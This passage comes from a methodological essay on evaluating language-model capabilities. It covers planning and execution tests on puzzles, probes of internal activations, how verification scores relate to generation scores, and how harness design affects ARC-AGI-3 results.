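But the test also kept the model from writing down a plan and following it, because each request was a new one and the model had to reply with a single number and no explanation. It might have made one plan on one turn and a conflicting plan on the next. GPT-5-Thinking had solved 15 of these 50 boards unaided, so it could apparently plan some solutions, yet it solved none with help. Part of that drop may come from the prompt, which no longer included worked examples of full solutions. When given only the rules, without those examples, GPT-5-Thinking had solved just four boards,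 and the difference between four and none could be luck.

The loops may not show poor planning either. The prompt told the models not to undo the previous move. A player who obeys needs at least 12 moves to return to an earlier position, by sending the gap three times around a 2×2 block. Any run that looped sooner broke the instruction, which is a different failing from poor planning. The evaluator can prevent such reversals by removing the last-moved tile from the list of legal moves. It would also be fairer to let the model write a short plan with each move and, on the next turn, to show it that plan and the positions it has already visited.

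To see whether legal moves make progress, Schepanowski and Ling added up how many squares each tile was from its proper place. GPT-5-mini reduced this total by only about six in nearly 47 moves. But each move raises or lowers the total by one, and many boards can't be solved without some moves that raise it. The puzzle has so few positions that a search program can calculate the fewest moves needed to solve any solvable board, which is a better measure of progress.

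An evaluator can learn some of this without intervening, by replaying a finished plan. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, call a plan valid if it breaks no rules, and successful if it also reaches the goal. They asked DeepSeek V3 for routes between two rooms on an 8×8 grid with walls. Only 16% of its routes were valid, and none were successful. When the model had to write its reasoning in a fixed format like a program trace, 40% were valid and 33% successful.

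Kumar and Cohen then ran the model on 60 practice problems and added to the prompt the correct answers for individual steps it had got wrong. On new problems, 89% of its routes were valid, and all of those reached the goal. On this grid, the corrections included some legal moves that were not on a shortest route, so the examples may have taught the model route-finding as well as where the walls were. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model could find a route once it knew where the walls were. To isolate rule-breaking, an evaluator should correct only illegal moves, as Kumar and Cohen did in Blocksworld.

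### When an agent leaves its own plan

A model can also write a plan and then fail to follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents, which are models that act in an environment over many turns. Their tests included ALFWorld, with 134 household tasks in a text-based world, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 software repairs.

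The model first chose a type of plan: a fixed list of steps, a list to revise along the way, a set of subgoals for separate workers, or several alternative plans to try. In one condition, the model received its plan as text and picked one action at a time, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. In the other, an executor, a program designed for one type of plan, controlled the order of the work.

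Without an executor, DeepSeek-V4 carried out its declared steps in order in only 27% of household tasks and 25% of repairs. In household tasks, the rate was 37% for plans with four or five steps, 21% for those with six or seven, and zero for longer plans. These figures are approximate because they come from a program that agreed only modestly with two human readers, who agreed about as modestly with each other.

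The table shows DeepSeek-V4's success rates.

| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan supplied as text | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Three runs without a plan, best chosen by a judge | 52.6% | 41.0% |
| Executor for the type of plan the model declared | 72.1% | 41.5% |
| Best single executor | 91.8% | 44.2% |

The paper mainly compares supplying a plan as text with using the best single executor. The executor raised success from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld but only from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified. It ran on every task, whatever plan the model had declared, and the researchers identified it as the best from the results. Matching the executor to the declared plan gave smaller gains of 24 points on ALFWorld and 5.5 points on SWE-bench Verified.

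The two tests may have given different results because their plans leave different amounts of work to the model. A household step such as "take the mug" is easy, so an agent that completes the steps in order will usually succeed. A repair step such as "fix the function" still leaves the hard part to the model. In line with this, all four executors failed on about 45% of the repairs but only 5% of the household tasks.

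Extra attempts explain some of the gains. The best executor on ALFWorld tried an average of 3.3 plans per task, and a judge model then chose one of the results. Three runs without a plan, with the same kind of judge, reached only 52.6%, so retrying can't explain most of the improvement there. The subgoal executor, which doesn't try alternative plans, also reached 84%. But on software repairs, three runs without a plan did almost as well as the matched executor.

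It is also unclear how much of the gain came from following the plan. The model wrote a new plan for each executor, in that executor's format, so both the plans and the way the agent carried them out differed. On software repairs, the subgoal executor, which performed best, completed only 16% of its planned steps within the action limit in the one run that measured this. A cleaner test would give the generic agent and the executor the same plan and the same number of attempts and actions.

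Oota and colleagues compared the models' choices of plan type with random choices that used each type equally often, and found no reliable advantage for the models' choices. The gains therefore aren't evidence that the models could match the type of plan to the task.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose an evaluator tests one model on 100 boards of the 8-puzzle, each with a shortest solution of 20 moves. The scores are invented.

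| Condition | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unaided | 20 |
| Plan supplied | 92 |
| State supplied | 35 |
| State supplied and moves checked | 37 |

The model fails 80 boards unaided, and in 55 of them its first mistake is an illegal move. These mistakes may be execution errors, but a model can also make an illegal move because it has no good plan and is trying to force a solution.

In the plan-supplied condition, the model receives a list of 20 legal moves and must give the resulting board. None of the lists ends at the solved puzzle, so the model can't answer correctly by giving the solved board without following the moves. It gives the right board for 92 lists, which implies an accuracy of about 99.6% per move. With perfect planning and the same error rate, it would solve about 92 boards unaided, so errors at this rate explain few of its failures. It may make more errors when it also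 has to plan, though, so the evaluator can't yet rule out execution errors as an explanation.

When software keeps track of the board, the model solves 35 boards. It solves 21 that it had failed unaided and fails six that it had solved. If the help made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in a thousand. The model therefore seems to have failed some boards unaided because it lost track of their state.

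Limiting the model to legal moves adds only two boards, which could easily be luck. The evaluator finds few illegal moves in the state-supplied runs. The model can evidently follow the rules, and most of its illegal moves in the unaided test probably came from errors in tracking the board.

That leaves 63 boards the model can't solve even when it sees the true position and can only make legal moves. A program that picks legal moves at random solves none of the boards within the 50-move limit, so the model's 37 successes don't come from moving at random. On the failed boards, the model typically gets from 20 moves away from a solution to about 11, as measured by a search program, then makes no further progress. Most of the remaining failures look like poor choices of moves.

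The model may still have made good plans and forgotten them between turns. The evaluator repeats the previous condition, but lets the model write down its plan and reread it before each move. If the score rises to 80, forgetting the plan was the main problem. If it stays near 37, planning is probably the model's main weakness on these boards, and losing track of the board is a smaller one.

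## Checking the result against probabilities and internal activations

A model that gives the wrong verdict on a candidate answer in a verification test may still be able to tell that answer from a correct one. To give the right verdict, the model has to understand the question, work out what counts as correct, apply that standard to the candidate and state its verdict in the required form, and it can fail at any of these steps.

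An evaluator can check a model's stated verdict against the probabilities the model assigns to a correct and an incorrect text. The evaluator can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. Both methods need more access than users get to most commercial models, so they mainly suit open models.

### Comparing probabilities instead of asking

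"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only at the point under test. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the words before it. Both sentences begin with "Every child", so only the last two words affect the comparison. Suppose the model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 and "have" 0.001, then gives "studied" a probability of 0.002 after "has" and 0.003 after "have". The products are 0.00008 for the correct ending and 0.000003 for the wrong one. The correct sentence is about 27 times as probable, so the model passes the test without answering a question about grammar.

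The sentences must match closely because probability also depends on length and on how common the words are. A grammatical sentence about an obscure topic can be less probable than an ungrammatical one about the weather. The method also works on puzzles. An evaluator could give the model the first four moves of a Tower of Hanoi solution, then compare the probability of the correct fifth move with that of an illegal one.

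Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with prompts such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" They tested six older models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Comparing probabilities directly nearly always did at least as well as prompting. Prompts worked better when they showed both sentences than when they asked about one at a time.

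Hu and Levy propose that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, while its answers to prompts are performance. On this view, a model that fails a prompted test may still have the ability being tested. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time and resources don't help it. That argument is now weaker, because reasoning models often do better when they can write more before answering.

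Comparing probabilities still tests performance, though it places fewer demands on the model. Predicting the next word is itself a task, and word frequency or phrasing can affect the result.

For facts, asking the model whether an answer is correct can even work better than measuring the probability that it writes that answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that the probability of the word "True" in reply to this question ranked answers better for all three of their models and all four kinds of fact. When they asked Gemma 2 9B who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, it gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. (BMW makes an engine called the B58.) When they asked whether each answer was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", so it still could not separate the two.

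### When the model always says yes

The probabilities a model gives the verdict words can reveal a simple fault that looks like missing knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

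The researchers then looked at the margin, which measures how strongly the model favoured "YES" over "NO". The model favoured "YES" for every conclusion, but usually more strongly for the valid ones. The margin ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 88.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.887). The model could largely tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, but its threshold for answering "YES" was far too low. Setting a new threshold using other logical structures raised accuracy to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly by shifting the margins.

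Changing the threshold does not fix every problem with verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter model in the same family gave neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 of its 1,200 free replies. When the researchers replaced the two words with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margins were almost perfectly reversed in one version of the prompt (an AUROC of 0.03). The model had apparently attached the letters to the wrong verdicts.

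An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal from the margins before training a probe. Letting the model reason may also help. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the smallest model reached 90.2% accuracy, about the same as a probe on its activations when it answered immediately.

### Training a probe on the activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a probe, the evaluator shows the model many candidates whose correctness is known and records the activations at one point, usually the last token before the verdict. The evaluator then fits a logistic regression that weights these numbers to predict whether a candidate is valid, tests this probe on candidates from other questions, and compares its predictions with the model's verdicts.

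Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared probes of Qwen3.5 models' internal activations with the models' stated judgements on planning questions, such as what an action changes or whether it can ever become possible. The probes had a mean accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the stated judgements.

| | Model's judgement right | Model's judgement wrong |
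|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32.0% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18.0% |

The figures for right judgements can be calculated from the two accuracies. Huang and colleagues use the term "externalisation failures" for the 32.0%, where the activations support the right verdict but the model gives the wrong one.

That category also includes lucky guesses by the probe. A coin toss would be right on half of the model's errors, or 25% of all samples. If the probe's errors were unrelated to the model's, a probe with an accuracy of 0.66 would put about 33% of all samples in this category, almost exactly what the researchers found. If we assume that the probe guesses at random whenever it finds no useful information, it found some in only about 28% of the model's errors, or 14% of all samples.

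The evidence is much stronger for questions about what an action changes. The probe's accuracy on these was 0.88, and externalisation failures made up 45.0% of the samples. Since the probe was wrong on 12% of samples, it was right on at least 79% of the model's errors. For questions about whether an action can ever become possible, the probe's accuracy was about 0.58, so it may have been right by luck in many of the externalisation failures, which made up 29.7% of samples.

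A poor threshold might also explain part of the gap, as it did for Qwen3-0.6B, which also scored 0.50. Comparing a probe with stated judgements can't show how much of the probe's advantage would remain once the threshold was corrected.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether their categories predicted which questions a model could answer with help. They gave a model a computed list of everything reachable in each problem, expecting this to help mainly where both the probe and the model had been wrong. With the list, the model correctly answered 14.3% of those questions and 12.2% of the externalisation failures, with no detectable difference between the two. This result does not support the idea that the two kinds of failure have different causes.

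In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) used probes on minimal pairs that test linguistic form and meaning. A pair about form might contrast "The cats annoy Tim" with "The cats annoys Tim", and a pair about meaning might contrast the claim that a whisk adds air to a mixture with the claim that a cup does. On syntax, the probes scored 97%, prompting scored 56.1%, and direct probabilities scored in between. The probes did better on form than on meaning. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions improved their prompted answers about form but hardly changed the probes' scores.

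He and colleagues conclude that direct probabilities can also underestimate competence, and they treat the probe as a reliable measure of it. However, their probes learned from many labelled sentences, while the prompts gave the models no examples, so some of the difference may come from the extra training.

Gekhman and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same factual question. Their probe beat the best measure based on output probabilities by 40% on average, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A badly placed threshold can't explain this, because ranking uses no threshold. In the Volvo example, the probe scored both correct answers above every wrong one, although its highest score was only 0.47. A better-worded question might still have narrowed the probe's advantage.

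### What a successful probe may have learned

A probe may have learned to do the task from its training examples. Activations contain a lot of information about the text, so the probe may combine details that the model never combines. It may also rely on superficial clues, such as the word "not" if most of the false conclusions contain it.

One check is to shuffle the correctness labels and train the probe again. If it still does well on new candidates, something is wrong with the test. Shuffling doesn't catch a probe that relies on superficial clues, because it also breaks the link between those clues and the correct labels. A control task trains the probe on arbitrary labels that follow a consistent rule, such as a random but fixed label for each word. A probe that learns these easily could have learned the real task without relying much on what the model had computed.

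Villuri and colleagues looked for such clues by removing the premises. A probe given only the conclusion still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing that the probe had with the premises didn't require checking the logic. The premises mattered much more when a false conclusion used the same words as the true one but swapped who did what. The AUROC was then 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

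They also tested the probe on logical structures absent from its training, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising patterns. In another test, the prompt listed an ant's moves on a grid and gave an endpoint, and the model had to say whether that endpoint was right. The false endpoints were the true endpoints of other routes, so the endpoint alone did not show whether it was right. For routes of four to six moves, the probe's AUROC was only 0.58, so this simple probe could not easily work out the answer by itself.

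The information a probe detects may also not be specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites work in which predictors trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes trained on a model's own activations. An evaluator can check this by training the same kind of probe on another model's activations for the same candidates. If the second probe does equally well, the first may only have detected that some questions or answers are easy to judge.

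Even if the activations contain information about correctness, the model may not use it to reach its verdict. The activations probably also contain the candidate's length, for example, but that doesn't mean length affects the verdict. To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, the researcher has to change it in the activations and see whether the verdict changes.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested which activations could control the verdicts of two models that judged computer programs. They took a program the model had correctly accepted and one it had correctly rejected, then copied part of the activations from one run into the other. If the verdict changed to match the copied activations, that part could control the verdict. They trained a method to find the part that changed the verdict most reliably,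 and compared that part with random parts of the same size.

When the programming language changed, a probe on this part predicted better than the other methods whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were right, beating the best of them by 0.04 in AUROC. This advantage did not carry over consistently to the other model, gpt-oss-20b, or to a different set of programming problems. Campos and colleagues also warn that changing the verdict by altering activations does not prove that the model normally represents correctness there, because the altered activations can work through pathways the model does not usually use.

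Claims about hidden knowledge need a slightly different intervention because they concern information that did not affect the verdict. The evaluator can apply the same change to every candidate, such as amplifying the pattern the probe associates with validity in whichever direction it already points, and check whether balanced accuracy rises. Random patterns of the same strength serve as the control. This is fairer than strengthening the pattern for valid candidates and weakening it for invalid ones, which uses the evaluator's knowledge of the right answers and could simply push the model toward them.

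The studies that trained probes ran very different checks.

| Study | Control for what the probe could learn | New types of problem | Altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Shuffled targets, but only for another probe | Yes, but only for another probe | No |
| He and colleagues | Random vectors in place of activations | No, only new sentences | No |
| Villuri and colleagues | Shuffled labels and missing premises | Yes, new logical structures | No |
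| Campos and colleagues | Random parts of the activations | Yes, new problem sets and programming languages | Yes |

The other probe in the planning study predicted how difficult each question was, so the checks on it don't test the probe for validity. He et al. gave each sentence its own random vector and lowered the real probe's score if a probe on these vectors beat chance. That can catch a probe that memorises individual sentences, but not one that relies on particular words, because the random vectors contain no information about words. Gekhman et al. trained their probe on about 2,000 separate questions, which kept the tested facts out of its training, but the training and test questions covered the same four kinds of fact.

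## What a difference between the scores shows about the model

An evaluator may now have a generation score, a verification score and the result of a test with externalised execution. The table lists four patterns these results can form, along with the conclusion each pattern supports, other possible explanations for the same scores, and tests that could distinguish between them.

| Pattern | Conclusion it supports | Rival explanations | Tests that could separate them |
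|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies but does not generate | The model can tell correct answers from these wrong ones | The wrong candidates were too easy, or the generation test required too long an answer | Harder wrong candidates on the questions the model failed; shorter answers |
| Generates but does not verify | The model's verdicts are a poor filter for answers | It memorised the answers, or it says yes too readily | Changed rules; a choice between two candidates; solving before judging |
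| Succeeds only with outside execution | The model can specify a procedure that works | It recalled a known program, or had more attempts | Changed rules; the same program traced by the model; equal attempts |
| Fails throughout | The test found no sign of the ability | The model misread the instructions, the questions were too hard, or the scorer was faulty | New wording; easier questions; a known correct answer run through the scorer |

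A model that can verify answers but not generate them may only be good at rejecting the kind of wrong answer used in the test. In the Tower of Hanoi, wrong moves that are legal make a harder test than illegal ones. With eight disks, the shortest solution starts by moving the smallest disk to the spare peg. A player who moves it to the goal peg instead, and continues in the same pattern, makes 255 legal moves and puts the tower on the wrong peg. The evaluator can show the model various positions and ask whether a given legal move begins a shortest solution from there. If the model does well on this but still writes incorrect lists of moves, it probably knows the method but makes mistakes when using it.

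A model that can generate correct answers but not verify them is stranger, at least when each question has only one right answer. It could check a candidate answer by solving the question again and comparing the two answers. If the model answers correctly 80% of the time, this method accepts 80% of correct candidates. It accepts a wrong candidate only when the model makes the same mistake, which can happen at most 20% of the time. Balanced accuracy should therefore be between 80% and 90%.

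If the model's verification score is well below what would be expected from its generation score, the evaluator can have it solve each question in a separate conversation and use software to compare its answer with the candidate. A higher score from this method would show that the model could solve the questions well enough to check the candidates but did not use that ability when it saw them. This method doesn't work for proofs or for puzzles with many solutions, because a correct candidate may differ from the model's own answer.

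### Turning a verifier into a generator

According to one argument, anyone who can verify answers can also generate one, by checking each possible answer until one passes. This works for 4×4 Sudoku, which uses the digits 1 to 4. Only 288 completed grids obey the rules, so a perfect verifier needs at most 288 checks to find the one that fits the puzzle. Writing out all 288 grids takes 4,608 digits, well within the output limit of a reasoning model.

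But somebody has to supply the list, and a model that can write down the 288 valid grids already knows a good deal about generating them. If it knew only that each row contains the digits 1 to 4 once, it would have to go through 24⁴ = 331,776 grids. Ordinary 9×9 Sudoku has about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids, and a program that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 200,000 years.

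Sudoku programs are fast because they backtrack from an unfinished grid as soon as two digits clash, which rules out huge numbers of completed grids at once. A verifier is therefore much more useful for search if it can judge a partial answer. To find out whether a model could solve problems this way, an evaluator should include partial answers in the verification test.

Search also needs a verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is 99.5%, but out of 100,000 candidates, it accepts all 100 correct ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, or about ten wrong answers for each correct one.

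For half of the accepted answers to be correct, the verifier could accept at most 0.1% of wrong candidates. Checking every candidate twice might do better. If the errors in the two checks are independent, only 0.01% of wrong candidates pass both, and 91% of the accepted answers are correct. But if the verifier accepts the same wrong candidates both times, the second check removes none of them.

Even the small Sudoku search becomes unreliable with this verifier. About three of the 287 wrong grids will pass, so if the grids come in random order, the first one the verifier accepts is correct only a third of the time. On a 9×9 puzzle, the search would stop after about 100 grids, almost certainly with a wrong answer.

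A model can therefore score high on verification and near zero on generation. The evaluator can also test the argument directly by having a program list the candidates and the model judge them. If this finds the solution to most 4×4 puzzles, the model's verdicts are good enough to search 288 candidates. Reporting that the model solved the puzzles would still be misleading, because the program generated the candidates.

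### How much a failure counts

Millière and Rathkopf call success and failure "defeasible evidence", meaning that further facts can overturn it. How much a failure should count depends on how often a model with the ability would fail the same test. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the model has the ability. The test requires a very long answer, so a model with the ability would fail it 40% of the time, while a model without it would fail 95% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or 30%. If the evaluator instead required a shorter answer, a model with the ability might fail only 5% of the time, while a model without it would still fail 95% of the time. A failure on this version alone would lower the chance from 50% to 5%.

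Removing an obstacle can even reverse a conclusion. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had not. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

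Removing an obstacle to the model's performance must not teach it the ability being tested, as examples in a prompt might. Some other obstacle may always remain, but if the model still scores no better than chance after the evaluator has removed every plausible one, the evaluator can reasonably conclude that the model probably lacks the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a success because the model's method differs from a human one, a habit they call mechanistic chauvinism. A model with an unusual method of addition can still add if the method is general, but a model that looks up memorised sums cannot add, because it has no way to handle new numbers.

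*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from failures of execution. Zhang uses "comprehension" to mean the ability to explain a procedure and "competence" to mean the ability to carry it out reliably, so the title describes a difference between two kinds of performance. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 could describe the method for comparing decimals perfectly, but it gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9 and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 (the correct answer is −0.79).

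Zhang attributes this to how language models work. A model learns the meaning of a number from many contexts, including software, where version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. Its layers can approximate arithmetic but can't compute it exactly. And because training treats all text as something to predict, nothing connects the description of a method to its use.

The example casts some doubt on this account. While explaining the method, Claude worked through the same comparison and correctly concluded that 9.90 was greater than 9.11, so it could carry out the method at least once when it wrote down the steps. It seems more likely that Claude failed to use the method when asked a direct question than that it was unable to carry it out. Zhang could reply that the worked example was just another familiar pattern. An evaluator could check this with long random decimals, asking for an immediate answer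 in one condition and written steps in the other. If the written steps work on numbers the model has never seen, memory is a poor explanation for the correct answers.

Zhang's analysis covers models without tools or explicit reasoning aids. In Zhang's view, a chain of thought works around the limits without removing them, and newer reasoning models probably share them, though Zhang leaves testing this to future work. This view may be right about what a network can do in a single pass. But if the question is what the model can do when it writes out its reasoning, a correct answer reached that way counts as a success.

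### Success across equivalent problems

A single correct answer can come from luck, memory or an instruction that happens to give the right result. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition that excludes such cases. A model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model counts as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, so the definition doesn't assume that models have intentions.

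They suggest testing this by changing the question. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and writing "plus" instead of "+" should not. A model told to answer 57 to everything gets the original sum right but fails this test. The evaluator discards answers that fail and measures success on the rest.

The test can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. For a task such as translation, almost any change to the text matters, so there may be no harmless change to try. Discarding answers can also inflate a model's score, because an answer that changes with irrelevant wording counts as a non-attempt and is left out. Harding and Sharadin tell evaluators to be wary when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions.

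*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) sets a stricter standard, in which a model meets the competence condition only if it answers correctly across a whole family of problems, including larger ones and equivalent wordings. The main test lists comparisons between neighbours in a line of people, in shuffled order, and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. One version might state that Amy is in front of Bob, and the equivalent version that Bob is behind Amy. The lines range from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts at each length.

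With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original prompts correctly but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. Guessing would score about 50% on the original prompts and 25% on pairs. In 32.7% of pairs, the model got one version right and the other wrong. If we discard those pairs as non-attempts, it got both versions right in 84% of the rest. Discarding them applies only the harmless half of the test that Harding and Sharadin propose. The model's score is 57%, 78% or 84%, depending on how we treat the inconsistent answers.

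Average accuracy can hide this inconsistency. Over all lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original prompts and 72.0% on the equivalent ones, which is not a significant difference. Yet in 32.9% of pairs, it got only one of the two prompts right. Consistency alone is also a poor measure, because a model that always says yes never contradicts itself. When the prompts used "left" and "right" instead, GPT-4.1 said yes to 78% of the original prompts, although yes was correct for only half.

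A perfect score on familiar wording may show very little about the model. Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on similar problems that used other relations, and it scored 100% on those. But its answers to the two versions of the front-and-behind problems agreed only 57% to 58% of the time, about the same as before training.

The standard is arguably too strict as a test of competence under ideal conditions. A person who understands "in front of" could easily make a mistake with 1,024 names. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) notes that people also find a logic puzzle easier when it is about underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers. We don't usually conclude from this that people can't reason.

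Some of the failures came from limits on computation. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original prompts rose from 77.1% with no reasoning to 99.9% with high effort, and its two answers then agreed in 99.4% of pairs. Qwen3.5-27B, with a limit of 24,000 tokens, was right almost every time it finished, but counting unfinished answers as wrong lowered its scores to 87.0% and 79.1%. But GPT-5.4 still made errors at high effort with 2,048 people and a somewhat different set of prompts. It scored 94.0% on the original version and only 65.0% on the equivalent one, although no answer hit the output limit.

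The task also has a shortcut. The people at the ends of the line have only one neighbour each, so a single sentence containing either name answers the question. A model can therefore answer correctly without working out the whole order, and it may answer wrongly only because it couldn't find the sentence. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this, and that no finite test can prove a model will succeed on the whole family. Even after 200 successes in 200 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

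An evaluator comparing generation with verification can include two equivalent versions of each question in both tests and report how often the model gets both versions right. This method is most useful for showing where a model is reliable. The scores still need the usual correction for guessing.

### The model or the system around it

If a person or a program helped, a correct answer may be weak evidence of the model's own ability. Kambhampati suggests asking whether the help was manual or automatic, who certified the final answer, and whether the hints added knowledge of the problem or only prompted the model to try again. If a person who knows the answer steers the model, Kambhampati gives that person the credit and the blame. If a sound verifier checks the answers, the model supplies the ideas and the verifier guarantees the result.

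Kambhampati doesn't count supplying ideas as planning, and he counts a correct guess as reasoning only if the system can also verify it. By this standard, a model that scores high on generating answers but can't verify them does not reason.

One objection is that a verifier can't approve a plan that nobody proposes. To measure the model's contribution, the evaluator can keep the verifier and replace the model with a program that proposes random legal plans, with the same number of attempts. If the model finds far more solutions than the program, the difference is due to the model's proposals. Kambhampati could accept this, because he regards models as good sources of ideas, but he would want to know whether the ideas came from memory. He compares the problem to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round, which now mostly shows whether they have practised interview questions.

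According to Millière and Buckner, Kambhampati and colleagues found that the validity of a reasoning model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is right. A sensible-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model used the method it describes.

Harding and Sharadin instead identify the model with the network and treat prompts, sampling settings and surrounding software as conditions of the test. They think it makes sense to count software as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and that a very complex arrangement of software may amount to a new model. They also distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular product. For example, a model may still be able to write hate speech when a perfect content filter prevents the product from doing so.

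The ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much the surrounding software can affect a result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people, not just on how many games it solves. A program called a harness shows the model each position and passes its moves to the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports scores with two harnesses.

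| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves its private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation. Neither feature supplies a rule or a move, so Astra still had to work out how to play the games. Runs with the other harness cost less at every reasoning setting, so extra spending doesn't explain the gain.

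Whether 62.7% underestimates Astra depends on which ability is being measured. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and lets the model decide what to write down. The lower score is a fair measure if the ability includes good note-taking, but if the ability is learning an unfamiliar game, losing earlier thoughts after each move is an auxiliary factor. The people who set the human baseline could remember their earlier thoughts, which is a good reason to use the harness with context management when comparing Astra with them.

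The two harnesses differ in more than one way, so the scores don't show which feature helped. In the row for no reasoning, the score rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra writes no private reasoning at that setting, preserving it can't explain the rise, which must have another cause, perhaps compaction. Turning on one feature at a time would show which one matters.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the general point. The harness evidently isn't enough by itself, since Sol still did badly with both features.

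Comparing models across different harnesses exaggerates the progress between them. Many reports compared the 99.9% figure in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, with a score of 7.8% for Sol. The technology news site TNW published the same comparison, then pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

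ARC Prize also let Astra run code in another setup. Astra wrote board readers, search programs and planners for individual games, including a maze solver that it later extended to handle moving guards. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Harding and Sharadin's proposed definition requires a model to succeed under only one suitable set of conditions, so Astra's near-perfect score is good evidence that it has the general ability to play these games. But a company that plans to run Astra in a different harness needs a score from that harness.

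### Wording the result

The report should name the system that produced each score and the conditions of the test. It is usually safer to write that a system "did not" do something than that it "cannot", because failing under one set of conditions doesn't show that it would fail under others.

| Result | Too strong | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies but does not generate | The model knows the answers but cannot express them. | The model distinguished correct answers from these wrong ones on questions it had failed. |
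| Generates but does not verify | The model does not understand its own answers. | The model's verdicts did not reliably separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. |
| Succeeds only with outside execution | The model can solve the puzzle. | The model wrote programs that solved the puzzle when software ran them. |
| Fails throughout | The model lacks the ability. | We found no sign of the ability after removing these obstacles. |
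| Scores higher with another harness | The model has improved. | The same model scored higher with this harness than with that one. |

For a test of the Tower of Hanoi, with invented figures, the main finding might read as follows.

> We gave the model 200 eight-disk puzzles with random legal starting positions. It wrote a correct list of moves for 31% of them (95% confidence interval 25% to 37%). In a separate verification test, it accepted 88% of correct lists and rejected 80% of lists with one illegal move. We also asked it to write a program to solve each puzzle. When the model worked out the program's output itself, it was right 33% of the time. When software ran the same programs once, without feedback, 89% produced a correct list. Nine of the 200 programs used a general search. These results suggest that the model can usually specify a working procedure for this puzzle and that most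 of its errors with these programs came from carrying them out. We did not change the rules, so the model may have recalled the procedure from its training data. The incorrect lists in the verification test all contained an illegal move, so the test does not show whether the model can recognise a legal plan that fails to reach the goal. We tested one puzzle size, one set of instructions and one reasoning setting, and the results may not hold for others.
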